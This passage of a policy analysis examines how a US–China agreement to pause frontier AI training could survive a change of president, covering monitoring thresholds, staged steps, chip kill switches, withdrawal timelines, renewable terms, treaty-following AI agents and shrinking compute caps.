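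R ≥ P + e^(−mw)(T − P)

Rearranging gives the monitoring that the deal needs:

m ≥ ln((T − P)/(R − P)) / w

Gan uses illustrative payoffs of T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1. If the victim has 12 months to respond, a 32 per cent chance of discovery in that time is enough to deter cheating. Inspectors therefore do not have to find everything, but at that detection rate a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times out of three.

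The less time the victim has to respond, the more monitoring the deal needs, until the monitoring costs more than the deal is worth. In Gan's example, this happens once the response time falls below 6.9 months. The response time shrinks during a pause because companies keep installing chips, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. A country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The pause can therefore hold for only 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

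These dates depend on assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism applies more generally, and it gives negotiators a reason to limit chip production as well as training. The MIRI draft lets the Council limit both.

### Reciprocal and staged steps

Governments can make each side's restraint conditional on the other's. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later. Neither announcement required a treaty or a Senate vote. But the pledges included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised.

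An AI pause could begin in the same way, with each country free to resume if the other did. This protects a government from being the only one to stop, if it learns of a breach in time. But it does little to stop a new president who is content for both countries to resume.

The MIRI draft also describes stages leading up to the full agreement. The United States and China would start with joint declarations, then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resemble the early stages, although neither has publicly agreed to give notice of training runs.

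Early steps should be easier to keep, because a government that cheated on one would gain little and lose the larger benefits of later stages. This advantage ends once the full limit applies. If China would break the full limit in the earlier model, it would still do so after a gradual approach. Stages are more useful for testing inspections while a failure would still do limited damage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that stages could also give governments more time to hide chips.

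### Steps that are slow to undo

Physical steps can constrain even a later president who would ignore a signed agreement. Scher and colleagues think that if governments destroyed existing AI chips and closed the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. A president who wanted to break the limit would probably leave office before seeing any result.

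Both sides would have to make similar sacrifices. If China disabled chips in return for an American regulation, it would be as vulnerable to an American withdrawal as Iran was after the 2015 nuclear deal.

Destroying chips would also end valuable uses of AI that the agreement means to permit, so the MIRI draft keeps the chips and monitors them. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make leaving harder:

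- Each country could install switches that let the other shut down its clusters permanently.
- New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
- Countries could place important clusters in third countries, which could seize them after a withdrawal.

Any of these would slow an American exit whoever was president. But the Senate would be very unlikely to give China the power to turn off American data centres. Hackers might also take control of the switches, and in a crisis over Taiwan each country would have a reason to turn off the other's data centres first. Scher and colleagues expect that controls built into chips would need another two to five years of development before they could resist tampering by a capable government.

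### If a new president gave notice

Suppose the MIRI agreement takes effect in 2027 and a new American president gives notice of withdrawal on inauguration day, 20 January 2029. The agreement has no end date, but a party can leave on 12 months' notice under the usual "supreme interests" clause.

| Date | What the draft requires | What a determined president might do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2029 | Notify the technical body and keep all the limits | Give notice and remove the inspectors |
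| Rest of 2029 | Hand over or permanently disable large AI clusters and chip-making equipment | Keep them |
| 20 January 2030 | Leave without the means to build dangerous AI | Leave with the clusters intact |
| Afterwards | Accept that other countries may act against any project to build superintelligence | Rely on American power to deter them |

The duty to give up chips goes beyond anything Scher and colleagues found in earlier withdrawal clauses. If the president obeyed it, withdrawal would do almost no harm to China. But a president withdrawing to develop AI would have little reason to obey, and might not even need to refuse openly. Private companies own most of the clusters, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property for public use, so the president could say that he or she was waiting for Congress to provide the money.

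The threat of force would not solve this problem. Other countries might bomb a small state's data centre, but a Chinese attack on American ones would risk nuclear war. China would more realistically respond by resuming its own development.

If its inspectors lost access, China would at least know at once that it had to respond, even if the president claimed to be keeping the limits. It would then have to move quickly, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. China's chips would also be intact, so it could start its own run at the same time, although the United States would probably have more chips.

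The draft would therefore protect China well against a secret American breakout but do little to protect it against an open one. In the earlier model, it turns S into something close to P. An American statute capping training would add some delay, since it would still be in force after the United States withdrew from the agreement.

### Renewable terms

A limit could instead expire unless the parties renew it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely continuing development. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A party could also leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a major AI data centre has been built.

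A five-year agreement that began in early 2027 would expire in early 2032, so the president elected in 2028 could let it lapse without giving notice. This is a drawback of the flexibility that Koremenos found in the coffee agreements.

Finke worries most that developers who expect the limit to expire will spend its last years preparing for a race. They could buy chips, plan training runs and lobby against renewal. The agreement would have to restrict these preparations too, or the end of a pause could be more dangerous than its beginning.

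Another option is a limit that continues unless a party objects. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of battleship fleets, was to last until the end of 1936 and then continue until two years after any party gave notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the earliest possible date, but the other navies had two years to prepare. A president might not accept a two-year notice period for AI, but the same rule with a shorter period would keep the limit in force if a government was distracted or undecided.

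### Laws that create defenders

Domestic law can give people a stake in keeping the limit. The MIRI draft requires every country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers, explains which work is forbidden and punishes violations. The agency's staff, and the firms that sell it monitoring equipment, would have reason to oppose repeal. Scher and colleagues also cite a centre established in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. A similar programme could give AI researchers an income that did not depend on ending the limit.

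Some AI companies might also defend the cap. Those that already owned powerful models could keep selling access to them, while newcomers could not train anything comparable. But these companies would probably gain most if the cap disappeared, so their support might not last.

Congress could also make the cap easier to tighten than to loosen. A statute could set the maximum and let the agency lower it, but require a new law to raise it. That would avoid the weakness of the chip export controls, which presidents have relaxed without asking Congress. A president could still appoint officials who never lowered the cap or rarely enforced it.

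### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments build part of the promise into their AI agents, which would follow instructions except when these would violate a particular treaty. Such an agent might refuse to attack another country's power grid if the treaty forbade it. A government could then reassure a rival about how its agents behave without opening all its records to foreign inspectors.

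The proposal assumes that agents can interpret a treaty reliably, and it leaves difficult technical, legal and political questions for later work. It also has weaknesses as a safeguard against changes of government. China would need to confirm that American agencies were using the approved agents and had no unrestricted ones hidden in reserve. A new president could order developers to retrain or replace the agents. If the United States lawfully withdrew, even obedient agents would no longer have a treaty to follow.

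AI agents designed to follow treaties might still slow a president who decided to break the limit quickly. If AI systems did most AI research and refused to help with forbidden training, the president would first have to change or replace them. That might add days or months, depending on how hard the safeguards were to remove. For now, the idea suits rules on how governments use AI better than a limit on developing it.

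### The argument that a treaty would cost America its lead

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, oppose seeking an AI limit at all. They argue that leadership in AI is a central part of American security and that authoritarian governments would not honour an agreement, and they warn that rivals would catch up with the United States or overtake it if it restrained its companies. They also think that concerns about AI's dangers are exaggerated and that companies and governments would never give inspectors the access they would need.

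Gan's model supports part of this argument. If the United States stopped alone, a rival six months behind would catch up in about a year. A mutual pause would instead freeze the gap, as long as both sides complied. Scher and colleagues still concede that their agreement would give up the American technological lead. It would leave both countries below a cap that many companies have already passed, and the country with better algorithms could do little to extend its advantage.

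The size of that sacrifice is disputed. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, which could be decisive if AI systems soon begin to improve themselves rapidly. That is a reason to keep racing if American developers can control the result, but reaching superintelligence first has little value to someone who doubts that anyone can control it. The disagreement over treaties is therefore largely about how dangerous the technology is.

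McBride and Thierer's claim that rivals will never be bound is too strong, since the Soviet Union destroyed missiles under the INF Treaty. MIRI has collected Chinese statements since 2017 that show willingness to discuss AI governance, though discussion would require far less of China than inspections. A good design lets each country find out about a violation soon enough to respond, so it doesn't depend on either being trustworthy.

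Their objection about access is more persuasive. Inspectors can count chips without seeing how a model works, but the MIRI draft would require companies to show them all the training code and data for every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could not take copies away, but they could remember what they had seen. American companies already accuse Chinese rivals of exploiting their models, and would strongly resist such inspections.

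### A cap that has to keep falling

Better training methods would weaken a fixed cap on computation, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year, and Scher and colleagues assume threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold but calls its method unreliable. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from threefold to 60-fold. The table shows how long each rate would take to reduce the computation needed to train a model from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴.

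| Yearly fall in the operations needed | Time to fit under the MIRI cap |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

An AI limit could slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both bring larger benefits as training runs grow. If later advances are similar, a cap on the size of training runs would reduce the gains. The draft's ban on research would reduce them further, although it would be the hardest part to verify.

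Any continued progress in training efficiency would shorten a breakout. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run that takes 100,000 H100s a month today would take the same chips about nine hours in four years. The same gains would let a cheater use a smaller site, and satellites tend to miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. *The Closing Window* warns that controls on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

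A permanent limit would therefore need repeated tightening. Under the MIRI draft, a lower threshold lasts more than 30 days only if both the United States and China approve it. An American president could block every reduction for a four-year term without leaving the agreement or breaking its rules. At the threefold rate, developers could by then train models under the cap that would have needed 81 times as much computation when the term began.
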